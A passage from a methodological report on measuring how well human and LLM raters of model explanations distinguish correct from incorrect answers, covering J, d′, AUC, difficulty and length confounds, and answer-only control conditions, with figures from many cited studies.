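In the factuality check on Ye and Durrett's synthetic questions, J is almost the same for text-davinci-002 and OPT (0.467 and 0.462), but d′ is about 2.05 for text-davinci-002 and 1.51 for OPT (arithmetic). The true acceptance rate is 6.2 points higher for text-davinci-002 and the false acceptance rate is 5.7 points higher, so the two differences nearly cancel out in J. In d′, the 6.2-point difference, which is near the top of the range, raises the score by 0.68, while the 5.7-point difference, which is near the middle, lowers it by only 0.14 (arithmetic).

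J is the better choice here. Ye and Durrett's rule looked only for exact matches with the text, so it has no adjustable threshold. The higher d′ implies that a stricter version of the check would reach a J of 0.69 for text-davinci-002 and only 0.55 for OPT (arithmetic), but no stricter version exists. The difference in d′ would matter more if people had given the verdicts from a general impression.

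Even then it would rest on very few answers, because only 4 of text-davinci-002's 215 correct answers had a nonfactual explanation. If there had been 8, J would have fallen from 0.47 to 0.45, but d′ from 2.05 to 1.75 (arithmetic). At rates of exactly 0% or 100%, d′ is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people recognise AI teammates, applies a common correction, adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases. The corrected d′ therefore depends on sample size. For the strict rater and the 100 answers in the earlier example, it is 1.89. With ten times as many answers and the same rates, it would be 2.68 (arithmetic).

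The choice between J and d′ matters much less when both rates are far from 0 and 1. In the study by Palod and colleagues, for example, the full reasoning trace and the arguments for and against have the same J, and their calculated d′ values are close, at 0.57 and 0.54.

The main advantage of d′ is that it comes with a separate measure of leniency, the criterion. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models judged answers with and without plausible explanations. The explanations made the models less likely to reject incorrect answers, but also less likely to reject correct ones, by 10.7 to 11.6 percentage points on average. The criterion moved towards acceptance, while average discrimination showed no clear change. Accuracy would have been misleading for at least one judge, Gemma 3-27B, because it rose by 1.7 to 6.7 points even though the model's rejection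 rate for incorrect answers fell by 8.3 to 10.4 points.

### When false acceptances must be rare

The AUC includes thresholds at which the rater accepts half of the incorrect answers, which someone who publishes accepted answers without checking them can't use. The partial AUC covers only the part of the curve up to a chosen false acceptance rate, such as 10%. Dividing the partial AUC by that rate gives the average true acceptance rate over this part of the curve. With a 10% limit, the average is 5% for a rater with no discrimination.

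The strict and the lenient rater have the same AUC, 0.70. But over false acceptance rates from 0% to 10%, the strict rater accepts 43% of the correct answers on average and the lenient one 8% (arithmetic). The lenient rater accepts 60% of the incorrect answers, and the only way to get that below 10% is to reject accepted answers at random, which also rejects most of the correct ones.

If 75% of answers are correct, the odds that an answer is correct are 3 to 1. For 95% of accepted answers to be correct, the odds among them must be 19 to 1, so the rater has to accept correct answers at 6.3 times the rate of incorrect ones. For the five-point rater described at the beginning, this ratio is at most 1.6, even if only a 5 counts as acceptance.

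Confidence with a fairly typical AUC can be of little use for this purpose. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71, close to the average of published values. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model has to discard 52% of its correct answers. The equal-variance formulas for d′ give the same figure if the error rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly, with unanswered questions included in the total. By that definition, about 12% of the remaining answers would still be wrong, and cutting that share to 5% would mean discarding about 94% of the correct answers (arithmetic).

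The partial AUC needs a rating scale fine enough to produce points in the relevant part of the curve. The five-point rater accepts 25% of the incorrect answers even at the strictest threshold, so the curve to the left of that point is a straight line from the corner. Reporting the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers at that threshold, or giving raters a finer scale, is then more informative. The sample also needs enough incorrect answers, because with only 30 the lowest false acceptance rate above zero is 3.3%.

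### How well do readers of explanations discriminate?

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured the AUC of people who read a model's explanation and then stated the probability that its answer was correct. The 301 participants each judged 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects from MMLU, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions from TriviaQA.

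The study compares people's ratings with the models' confidence, which participants could not see. For the multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For the trivia questions, the researchers showed GPT-4o-mini its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability it assigned to "true". They sampled questions roughly evenly across the range of confidence, so the models were often unsure.

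| Model | Answers correct | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers, default explanations | AUC of readers, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.689 |

The 122 of 301 participants who read default explanations did only a little better than chance. Under the equal-variance model, an AUC of 0.59 works out to accepting, at best, 56% of correct answers and 44% of incorrect ones, while 0.75 works out to 68% and 32%. The models therefore had information about their own reliability that their explanations did not contain. Participants who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. For GPT-3.5, their AUC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and there was no evidence of a real difference.

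These values are specific to the questions the researchers selected. They drew those questions from a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, on which GPT-4o-mini was right 85% of the time and its confidence had an AUC of 0.85. Selecting questions evenly across confidence levels brought in more on which the model was unsure and lowered the AUC to 0.78. We can't tell from this how the readers would have done on the original sample.

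The AUC formula printed in the paper gives no credit for ties. This may only be shorthand, since the paper refers to the Mann-Whitney statistic, which normally gives half credit. If the researchers applied the formula literally, people's AUCs would be too low, because people tend to give round numbers and so produce more ties than a model's probabilities do. By simple arithmetic, ties would have to make up 29% to 38% of the pairs, depending on the model, to explain the whole gap between readers and models. In the five-point example above, 24% of the pairs are ties.

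The other 179 participants read modified explanations. These began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and they came in three lengths. The shortest was just that statement. People gave higher probabilities to answers with longer explanations, but the extra text probably didn't help them discriminate. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence that there was no difference. Participants saw all three wordings regardless of the model's confidence, so the wording could mislead them. The 0.54 is therefore not directly comparable to the 0.59 for default explanations.

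The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" where the confidence was at most 0.65, "sure" where it was above 0.75, and "somewhat sure" in between. Discrimination improved for all three models, and the calibration error also fell, from 0.264 to 0.150 for GPT-3.5. But no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence, and people might rely on such wording more, or less, after experience with it.

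The gains are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. The AUC for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.649 over all the cut-offs they tried, still above 0.589. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound either more sure or less sure, and the same selection gave AUCs of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM2.

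Better discrimination did not lead to better decisions on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also chose an answer themselves. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the reader has no better one. Participants accepted the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases.

### More recent results

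All three models in that study are old, and people might do better or worse with explanations from current ones. More recent studies tend to record verdicts, which let us calculate J and d′ but not the AUC of a graded rating. In the study by Palod and colleagues, which used answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, d′ was between 0.39 and 0.57 in the four conditions with explanations (arithmetic). An AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of 0.32, but the two studies' questions and participants differ too much to treat the higher values as progress.

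People did much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Participants who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers to law-school admission questions. When the model was wrong, they gave the right answer 47.5% of the time, so they accepted at most 52.5% of its incorrect answers. J is therefore at least 0.37 and d′ at least 1.17 (calculated from these percentages). The questions test reasoning more than specialist knowledge, so participants could probably check some of the answers.

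Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calculated d′ and c for data from earlier experiments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake hotel reviews. They counted only cases in which the AI contradicted a person's own judgement, so acceptance meant changing one's mind. Across ten datasets without explanations, people switched to the AI's view in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These rates give a J of 0.14, a d′ of 0.43 and a clearly strict criterion of 0.63. In four of the datasets, other participants also saw explanations, under 16 conditions, but neither discrimination nor the criterion changed in a consistent direction. Many of these explanations were highlighted words, heatmaps or similar examples, so the result may not apply to the fluent arguments that language models write.

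Researchers can compute an AUC from verdicts if they also ask people how confident they are. "Incorrect, very sure" then becomes the lowest rating and "correct, very sure" the highest. Palod and colleagues collected both verdicts and confidence ratings, so their design would allow this.

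## How can question difficulty create a link that the explanation did not?

The measures so far compare correct answers with incorrect ones, usually to different questions. A model gets easy questions right more often than hard ones. If its explanations of easy questions are also simpler and more familiar, raters will accept them more readily. Correct answers then get higher ratings on average, even if raters can't tell right from wrong answers to the same question.

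### Discrimination from difficulty alone

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It gets 90 of the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones right. The rater accepts 80% of the answers to easy questions and 40% of the answers to hard ones, regardless of whether they are correct (invented figures, with J by arithmetic):

| | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | J |
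|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 0 |
| Hard questions | 12 of 30 (40%) | 28 of 70 (40%) | 0 |
| All questions | 84 of 120 (70%) | 36 of 80 (45%) | 0.25 |

Three quarters of the correct answers are to easy questions, but only an eighth of the incorrect ones are, so comparing correct with incorrect answers largely means comparing easy with hard questions. The resulting J of 0.25 is higher than any in the study by Palod and colleagues, even though this rater cannot recognise a correct answer.

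The effect requires difficulty to influence both correctness and ratings. If the model got 60% of both the easy and the hard questions right, the pooled J would be 0. If accuracy did differ between the groups, but raters were more impressed by explanations for hard questions and accepted 80% of them, compared with 40% for easy questions, J would be −0.25.

Differences between questions can also hide real discrimination. Suppose a rater sees one right and one wrong answer to each of three questions, and gives them 3 and 2 points on the first question, 5 and 4 on the second, and 7 and 6 on the third. The right answer gets the higher rating on every question, so the AUC within each question is 1. But if we pool the six answers, the right answer has the higher rating in only 6 of the 9 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, which gives an AUC of 0.67.

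Topic and question format work the same way as difficulty. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) gives the example of a model that is strong in science and weak in history. Anyone who knows this can predict the model's errors fairly well just from the subject of the question. Yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by guessing than open ones.

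### Splitting the link in two

The covariance between ratings and correctness is the sum of a between-question part and a within-question part:

Cov(rating, correct) = Cov(average rating of a question, share of its answers that are correct) + average covariance within questions

Dividing the covariance by p(1 − p), where p is the base rate, gives J for accept-or-reject ratings and the gap between average ratings for graded ones. In the example, if we treat each of the two groups as a single question, the between part is 0.06 and the within part is 0. Since p is 0.6, J is 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25.

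A rater with some ability to tell correct from incorrect answers might accept 82% of correct and 62% of incorrect answers to easy questions, and 54% and 34% for hard ones. J is 0.20 in each group but 0.375 in the pooled sample. Differences in difficulty contribute 0.25 of the pooled J, and this ability contributes only 0.125 (arithmetic).

The AUC has a similar split. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, divides the pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer into those from the same question and those from different questions:

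pooled AUC = λ × AUC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUC between questions

Here λ is the share of pairs that come from the same question. If each question has only one answer, λ is 0. Collecting more answers per question hardly raises λ if the researcher pools answers across questions. With 100 questions and two right and two wrong answers to each, only 400 of the 40,000 pairs of right and wrong answers, or 1%, come from the same question.

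*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how far pooled AUC and within-question AUC can differ. A model answers an easy question correctly nine times out of ten and a hard question correctly one time out of ten. If every answer to the easy question gets a score of 1 and every answer to the hard question gets a 0, the pooled AUC is 0.9, but the AUC within each question is 0.5.

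A rater who recognises correct answers will also do well on pairs from different questions, so a high pooled AUC does not prove that difficulty is responsible. In Ye and Durrett's data, for example, J for factuality could partly reflect difficulty because each question had one answer per setting. But factuality also helped to choose among several answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

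### A judge that agrees about prompts more than about responses

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much the distinction matters for best-of-n selection. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the responses of language models, and four candidate responses to each prompt from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores.

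| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all responses | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Pairs of responses to one prompt with tied GPT-5 scores | 67% |
| Prompts where GPT-5's choice was the best response | 31.6% |
| Recovery: gain over random choice, as a share of the gain from perfect selection | 21.0% |

The correlation within prompts is calculated after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. If the two sets of prompt averages had been just as correlated but the correlation within prompts had been zero, the overall correlation would still have been 0.41 (arithmetic).

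Ties also contributed to the poor selection. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so responses nearly always tied for the top score and the choice between them was random. When GPT-5 compared two responses directly, over 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The scores had evidently left out much of the available information. But direct comparison isn't a reliable remedy, because in smaller tests where two judges compared all four candidates pair by pair, recovery was lower than with ordinary scores.

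Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier data release and describes them as proxies for true quality, not checked judgements of correctness. GPT-5 also rated whole responses rather than explanations specifically. So although the main result shows that a correlation across prompts can overstate a judge's ability to choose among responses, it does not show how well ratings of explanations track correctness.

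A replication on mathematics problems comes closer to this report's question because its labels record objectively whether each answer was correct. It used 512 problems with 32 candidate responses each. The correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems, and recovery was 30%. The gap between the two correlations is smaller than in the main study because only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems.

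Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 of the Arena prompts. For each of them, the overall correlation was higher than the one within prompts. But it ranked the judges in exactly the same order as recovery did, while the within-prompt correlation swapped two of them:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
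| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

So anyone picking a judge from this list by its overall correlation would have chosen well, but expecting a large gain from any judge with a moderate correlation would have been a mistake. Five judges are too few to tell whether the ranking would hold elsewhere.

### Easy wrong answers

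The choice of candidates can also inflate the results. Landesberg's data included a fifth, deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt. Adding it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. Among pairs without ties, GPT-5 ranked the better response first in 88.2% of cases, up from 67.6%. The increase came entirely from pairs that included the unhelpful response, which GPT-5 ranked correctly 98.2% of the time. Its accuracy on the other pairs was still 67.6%. Only four of the ten pairs per prompt include the unhelpful response, but they make up about two thirds of the pairs without ties (calculated from these percentages), because GPT-5 rarely gave tied scores to such different responses.

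Comparing answers to the same question doesn't solve this problem, because the unhelpful response answers that question too. Suppose a rater prefers the correct answer to a near miss 55% of the time and to an absurd answer every time. With three near misses, the AUC within the question is 0.55. With one near miss and two absurd answers, it is (0.55 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.85.

Researchers who need wrong answers sometimes write them or ask a model to argue for an option picked at random. These mistakes may be much easier to spot than the model's own. To estimate how a rater will do in practice, researchers need a sample that includes wrong answers the model gives on its own.

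### Comparing answers to the same question

The most direct way to remove difficulty is to keep the question fixed:

1. Sample several answers to each question from the model, with their explanations, and obtain a gold label for each answer.
2. Keep the questions that have at least one correct and one incorrect answer.
3. For each of these questions, calculate the AUC from all its pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, counting ties as half.
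4. Average the AUCs over the questions.

The result measures within-question discrimination, or how well the ratings separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) argues that the usual measures of confidence mainly compare different questions, so they can't show whether confidence helps choose among answers to one question.

If the rater is a model trained on labelled answers, the answers to any one question must all be in the training data or all be in the test data. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which looks for signs of correctness inside language models, follows this rule and also subtracts each problem's average before training. Human raters who see several answers to one question can compare them, and if the answers disagree, they know at least one is wrong. If people will normally see only one answer, each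 rater should rate only one answer per question, with strict and lenient raters spread evenly over correct and incorrect answers.

A regression with question effects does much the same as the within-question AUC:

rating = question effect + b × correct + error

Each question gets its own constant, which accounts for difficulty, topic and anything else its answers share. The coefficient b is then the average gap in rating between correct and incorrect answers to the same question. In the example with 3 and 2, 5 and 4, and 7 and 6 points, b is 1. Unlike the AUC, b treats all steps on the rating scale as equal. A common variant treats these constants as random effects, which assumes they are unrelated to correctness. That assumption is false if easy questions get higher ratings, and b will then include part of the effect of difficulty unless the regression also includes each question's share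 of correct answers.

Questions whose answers are all right or all wrong contribute nothing to either method. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, four independent answers will all be right or all be wrong 66% of the time. At a 30% chance, this happens 25% of the time. With ten answers, the figures fall to 35% and 3%. The result therefore mostly describes questions of medium difficulty. It leaves out questions that the model always gets wrong, perhaps because of a common misconception, where a convincing explanation may do the most harm. Reporting acceptance rates separately for questions with only right or only wrong answers recovers some of this information.

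Bulut used this kind of comparison to test a claim that a model's internal state shows early on whether it will solve a problem. A small reasoning model attempted each of 128 mathematics problems 256 times. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state after four tokens (words or parts of words) had an AUC of 0.85 on pooled attempts. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its AUC within problems was 0.50, which is chance level. These 22 problems contained 94% of all the failures, so the comparison left few failures out.

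An average within questions can still hide exceptions. When Bulut fitted a separate classifier to each of the 22 problems, three had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.92. In two of these, successful attempts were four to six times as long as failed ones. The average also changed slightly, from 0.496 to 0.515, when problems were weighted by their number of pairs instead of their number of failures, but neither value was clearly different from chance.

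### Adjusting for difficulty without repeated answers

Many existing datasets have only one answer per question. We can then compare questions of similar difficulty, provided we have a measure of difficulty.

Stratification means sorting the questions into groups, calculating discrimination in each group, and averaging the results. For the rater in the first example, this gives a J of 0 instead of 0.25. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared only attempts at questions with identical difficulty scores. The models' stated confidence still had an average AUC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. A new method for estimating confidence reached 0.79, though this restriction reduced its lead over stated confidence from 0.08 to 0.05. So real discrimination can remain after stratification. But stratification removes only the part of difficulty that the score captures, and wide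 groups still mix easier and harder questions. Groups that contain only correct or only incorrect answers drop out of the average.

Medical researchers face the same problem with age. The blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a marker for prostate cancer, rises with age, and so does the risk of cancer. Janes and Pepe, in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy*, propose a covariate-adjusted ROC curve and use it to calculate how well PSA detects cancer after allowing for age. The same method can be applied to ratings. For each correct answer, we calculate the share of incorrect answers to equally difficult questions that have a lower rating, counting ties as half. The average of these shares is the adjusted AUC. If the measure of difficulty is continuous, a statistical model can estimate how ratings of incorrect answers change with difficulty. Questions then don't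 have to be grouped by difficulty, but the result depends on the model being right.

If discrimination is the same at every level of difficulty, the adjusted curve is the curve for each level. If discrimination varies, the adjusted curve is a weighted average of those curves and may hide that the rater does well on easy questions and fails on hard ones. It then makes more sense to estimate discrimination separately for each level. Janes, Longton and Pepe, in *Accommodating covariates in ROC analysis*, distinguish separate estimation from adjustment and from a third approach, measuring how much a marker adds to prediction from the other information.

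All of these methods need a suitable measure of difficulty. Teachers' ratings or human test-takers' success rates may be poor substitutes for how hard a question is for the model. The model's own success rate over repeated attempts is a closer measure, but it must not be calculated from the other answers in the same sample. If two of four answers to a question are correct, the success rate among the other three is one-third for each correct answer and two-thirds for each incorrect one. As Bulut points out, a rate calculated this way ranks every incorrect answer to a question above every correct one. Using a separate set of attempts to measure difficulty avoids the problem.

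### Predicting correctness from the question alone

Question difficulty and topic can help predict whether an answer will be correct, even without the answer or its explanation. Seo and colleagues gave the text of each question to a language model with 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether a much larger model, LLaMA-3-8B, would answer correctly. The AUC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. Much of the highest value came from topics. When the researchers used different topics for the training and test questions in that dataset, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.58.

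Bulut found an even higher AUC using only whether other attempts at the same problem had succeeded, without looking at the question. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. The AUC was 0.87 over 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and 0.92 on 64 difficult science questions answered by a Llama model.

These values are higher than the AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read default explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. The datasets and models differ, so the comparison doesn't show that those readers relied on question difficulty. But even an AUC of 0.85 can come entirely from differences between questions.

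To measure what ratings add, a researcher can train one model to predict correctness from the question alone and another from the question and the rating, then compare their AUCs on new questions. Bulut did this with measurements from the first 512 tokens of a solution instead of ratings. The baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, a few statistics of its text and the name of the model that wrote the solution, and had an AUC of 0.83. Adding the measurements raised it to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17, which is too wide to rule out a useful improvement.

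This comparison keeps all the questions, but it credits the question with any information it shares with the rating. A rater who correctly notices that an explanation handles a hard problem poorly gets no credit for what the baseline could already predict from the question. The size of a gain is also hard to interpret when the baselines differ, because AUC points near 0.5 and near 0.9 aren't directly comparable. On the dataset with the large topic effect, a classifier using LLaMA's internal state was 6 points ahead of the question-only baseline (0.89 compared with 0.83), and 13 points ahead after the topics were separated (0.70 compared with 0.58). Seo and colleagues attribute the classifier's lead over the baseline to the model's awareness of its own knowledge.

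Question difficulty can matter even when a baseline meant to capture it predicts correctness poorly. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), word frequencies and lengths of questions and answers predicted the correctness of a model's second answer with an AUC of only 0.59, but these features may be poor measures of difficulty. A language model might measure it better. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) includes a prompt for predicting whether a named model will answer a question correctly, and the prompt does not show the answer.

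### Length

Length is another common confounder, though it is a property of the answer and its explanation rather than the question. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that incorrect responses tended to be longer than correct ones for nearly all the models tested. This pattern lowers the measured discrimination if raters prefer long explanations, as people did in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, and raises it if they prefer short ones.

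*UMAS* (2026), which estimates the uncertainty of systems of several language models, checked how much of its result came from length. Length alone predicted correctness with an average AUC of 0.66. Within four groups of similar length, this fell to 0.56. It stayed above the chance level of 0.5, probably because lengths still varied within each group. Adding the new uncertainty score to a regression on length raised the AUC by 5.6 points on average, so the score provided information about correctness that length did not.

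Length can also influence the gold labels. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven automatic ways of deciding whether an answer is correct. Some count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and these often favoured short answers. Length alone predicted their labels about as well as established measures of uncertainty did. But length came last when the labels came from language-model judges, which agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers. If both raters and labels favour short answers, their agreement will be too high even among answers to the same question, because those answers can differ in length.

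An experiment can separate the effect of length from the effects of other properties. *U-Space* (2026) kept the question and answer fixed and lengthened the reasoning without adding information relevant to the answer. Several uncertainty scores changed, even though the answer's correctness stayed the same. Researchers could pad explanations in the same way and see whether ratings change.

Not every study should adjust for length, however. If a model rambles when it cannot solve a question, a rater who distrusts rambling explanations is using real evidence. Adjusting for length removes this evidence along with any irrational preference for short texts, so the adjusted result shows only whether raters notice anything besides length.

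### Should difficulty be removed?

For someone deciding which questions to refer to an expert, difficulty is useful information. Suppose an expert has time to check 80 of the 200 answers in the first example (arithmetic):

| Answers sent to the expert | Errors found |
|---|---|
| 80 chosen at random | 32 |
| The 80 that the rater rejected | 44 |
| 80 answers to hard questions | 56 |

An expert who uses the ratings to choose which answers to check finds 12 more errors than by choosing at random, even though the rater can't tell right from wrong answers to equally difficult questions. Controlling for difficulty would make the ratings look worthless for a task where they help. But sending the expert hard questions works even better and doesn't require anyone to read an explanation, so ratings need to outperform that method to be worth using.

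In Landesberg's data, for example, GPT-5's average score for a prompt could not help choose among the four responses to that prompt, because all four shared the same average. But the average did help predict where a better judge would make the most difference. The gap between the top two scores captured almost none of the possible gain by itself. Combining it with the average captured 11% to 31%, depending on how many prompts went to the better judge.

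Zhou and colleagues combined information about question difficulty and answer correctness in one system. They tested five reasoning models on mathematics and science questions, measuring certainty by the probabilities the models gave to their next tokens. Certainty was better at distinguishing questions the models usually got right from those they usually got wrong than at picking out correct answers to the same question. Information about difficulty appeared early in a response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end. They therefore used early certainty to decide how many answers to generate, and late certainty to weight the answers in a vote. Compared with generating 256 answers to every question and taking an unweighted majority vote, this reduced computation by 82% and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%. Most of the benefit came from knowing which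 questions needed more attempts.

Information about difficulty doesn't help in choosing among answers to one question. It helps with referrals, but not when all the questions are about equally hard. If people send a model only the questions they can't answer themselves, the rater in the first example may see only hard questions, in which case J falls from 0.25 to 0. A pooled estimate is therefore suitable for referrals only if the test questions vary in difficulty about as much as those in actual use.

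Studies of explanations have a further reason to remove the effect of question difficulty, because a rater who judges only by the question would give the same ratings if the explanations were blank. If ratings separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question, the rater must be using more than the question. But the rater may still have recognised the correct answer without help from the explanation, and only a condition in which raters see the answer alone can show whether this happened.

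## How much of the discrimination comes from the explanation?

Someone who knows chemistry can often spot a wrong answer to a chemistry question without any help, so their ratings may separate correct from incorrect answers even if the explanation contributes nothing.

### The answer-only condition

In an answer-only condition, raters see the question and the answer and judge whether the answer is correct. Other raters judge the same answers with the explanations. The contribution of the explanation is the change in discrimination:

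gain = J with the explanation − J with the answer only

An invented example shows why the second term matters:

| | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists, answer only | 90% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Chemists, with explanation | 92% | 24% | 0.68 |
| Laypeople, answer only | 65% | 55% | 0.10 |
| Laypeople, with explanation | 75% | 45% | 0.30 |

The explanations helped only the laypeople. Researchers who always showed the explanation would find a J of 0.68 for chemists and 0.30 for laypeople, and might conclude that the explanations work best for chemists.

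In the study by Palod and colleagues, the full reasoning trace had a J of 0.21, and most of that (0.15) was a gain over the answer alone. The gain is uncertain because it combines the errors of two estimates and the study had so few participants. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.34 (arithmetic).

Researchers should decide at random which answers a rater sees with an explanation. If raters could choose, they would probably open the explanation when they were unsure, and the conditions with and without explanations would then contain different kinds of cases. Every answer should also appear in both conditions, so that question difficulty, which can produce a positive J by itself, affects both. But no rater should judge the same answer twice, because people remember their first verdict.

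*F1 is Not Enough!* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) lacks such a design. Forty people judged whether answers to 25 HotpotQA questions were correct, and each group saw the answers and explanations of a different system. People judged the answers of two new systems correctly more often than those of an older one, by 9 and 11%. The new systems' explanations may have been better, but their mistakes may also have been easier to notice, and the study cannot separate the two effects. Schuff, Adel and Vu excluded responses from people who already knew the answer. This reduces the influence of prior knowledge, but people who don't know an answer can still find it implausible.

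An explanation also adds material to the screen, which can influence people regardless of its content, as the effect of length in the study by Steyvers and colleagues suggests. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, controlled for this in a study of a program that reads handwritten digits. They randomly assigned 165 people to two groups. One group saw each classification with an explanation consisting of the three most similar images from the program's training data. The other group saw each classification with three unrelated digits in the same layout. Everyone rated from 1 to 5 whether the classification was correct.

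The explanations raised the average rating of wrong classifications from 1.62 to 1.82. Ratings of correct ones hardly changed (from 4.67 to 4.73), so the gap narrowed from 3.05 to 2.91 points. A second experiment with 184 people had a similar result. These participants could read the digits themselves and had almost nothing to gain from an explanation, but it could still make a mistake look more reasonable, for example by showing that the program had learned from zeros that look like sixes.

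For written explanations, a comparable control would be a text of the same length that only restates the question and answer. This control would isolate the effect of the explanation's content. The ordinary answer-only condition is still useful for checking whether the explanation is worth displaying at all.

### Highlighted evidence in QED

*QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment of this kind with question answering. The researchers divided 354 people into three groups, who judged answers to questions about short Wikipedia passages. The first group saw the question, the passage and the highlighted answer. The second also saw the sentence containing the answer highlighted. The third saw a full "QED explanation", which also marked phrases in the question and the passage that were supposed to refer to the same thing.

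The sample had 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, chosen to be difficult. The incorrect ones were a model's own mistaken guesses, and the correct ones were answers that the model had failed to give with confidence. Lamm and colleagues told the raters that the system was wrong about half of the time. The raters still marked about 71% of the answers correct:

| What raters saw | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | All answers accepted | J (arithmetic) |
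|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and answer | 90.4% | 55.7% | 73.1% | 0.35 |
| Sentence highlighted as well | 92.4% | 52.9% | 72.6% | 0.40 |
| Full QED explanation | 90.6% | 50.3% | 70.5% | 0.40 |

The explanation therefore accounts for about 0.05 of the total J of 0.40. Raters achieved the rest with the passage and the answer, and nearly all of the gain came from highlighting one sentence.

Even this small gain is uncertain for the full explanation. In a regression that allowed for differences between raters and between questions, Lamm and colleagues found that the full explanation raised the log-odds of a right verdict on incorrect answers by 0.25 and lowered them on correct answers by the same amount. Raters who only became stricter would produce this pattern. In the same regression, highlighting only the sentence raised the log-odds for both kinds of answer, by 0.15 and 0.10 (arithmetic),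 though neither effect was clearly different from zero. The raw percentages show no drop on correct answers, so the two analyses support different conclusions about whether the full explanation improved discrimination or only made raters less lenient.

People also wrote these explanations to imitate a system that reasons this way, and an actual model's explanations might have helped less. Because every group could read the passage, the experiment measures what highlighting adds for someone who already has the evidence. A reader without the passage would start from a lower J and could gain more.

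### A measure that starts from the answer-only verdict

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, build the answer-only verdict into the measure itself. They call it v_bal, for "balanced verifiability". A rater first judges each answer without the explanation. Together with the gold label, this verdict places the answer in one of four cells:

| | First verdict wrong | First verdict right |
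|---|---|---|
| Answer incorrect | rater accepted it | rater rejected it |
| Answer correct | rater rejected it | rater accepted it |

For each cell, Zhu and colleagues then calculate the share of answers that the rater judges correctly with the explanation. They average the four shares to get v_bal, giving each cell equal weight. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0 in both cells with incorrect answers and 1 in both cells with correct ones, so v_bal is 0.5 even if 90% of the answers are correct.

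The cells separate cases where an explanation corrects a wrong verdict from cases where it makes a right verdict wrong. A single J for the explanation condition doesn't show either effect.

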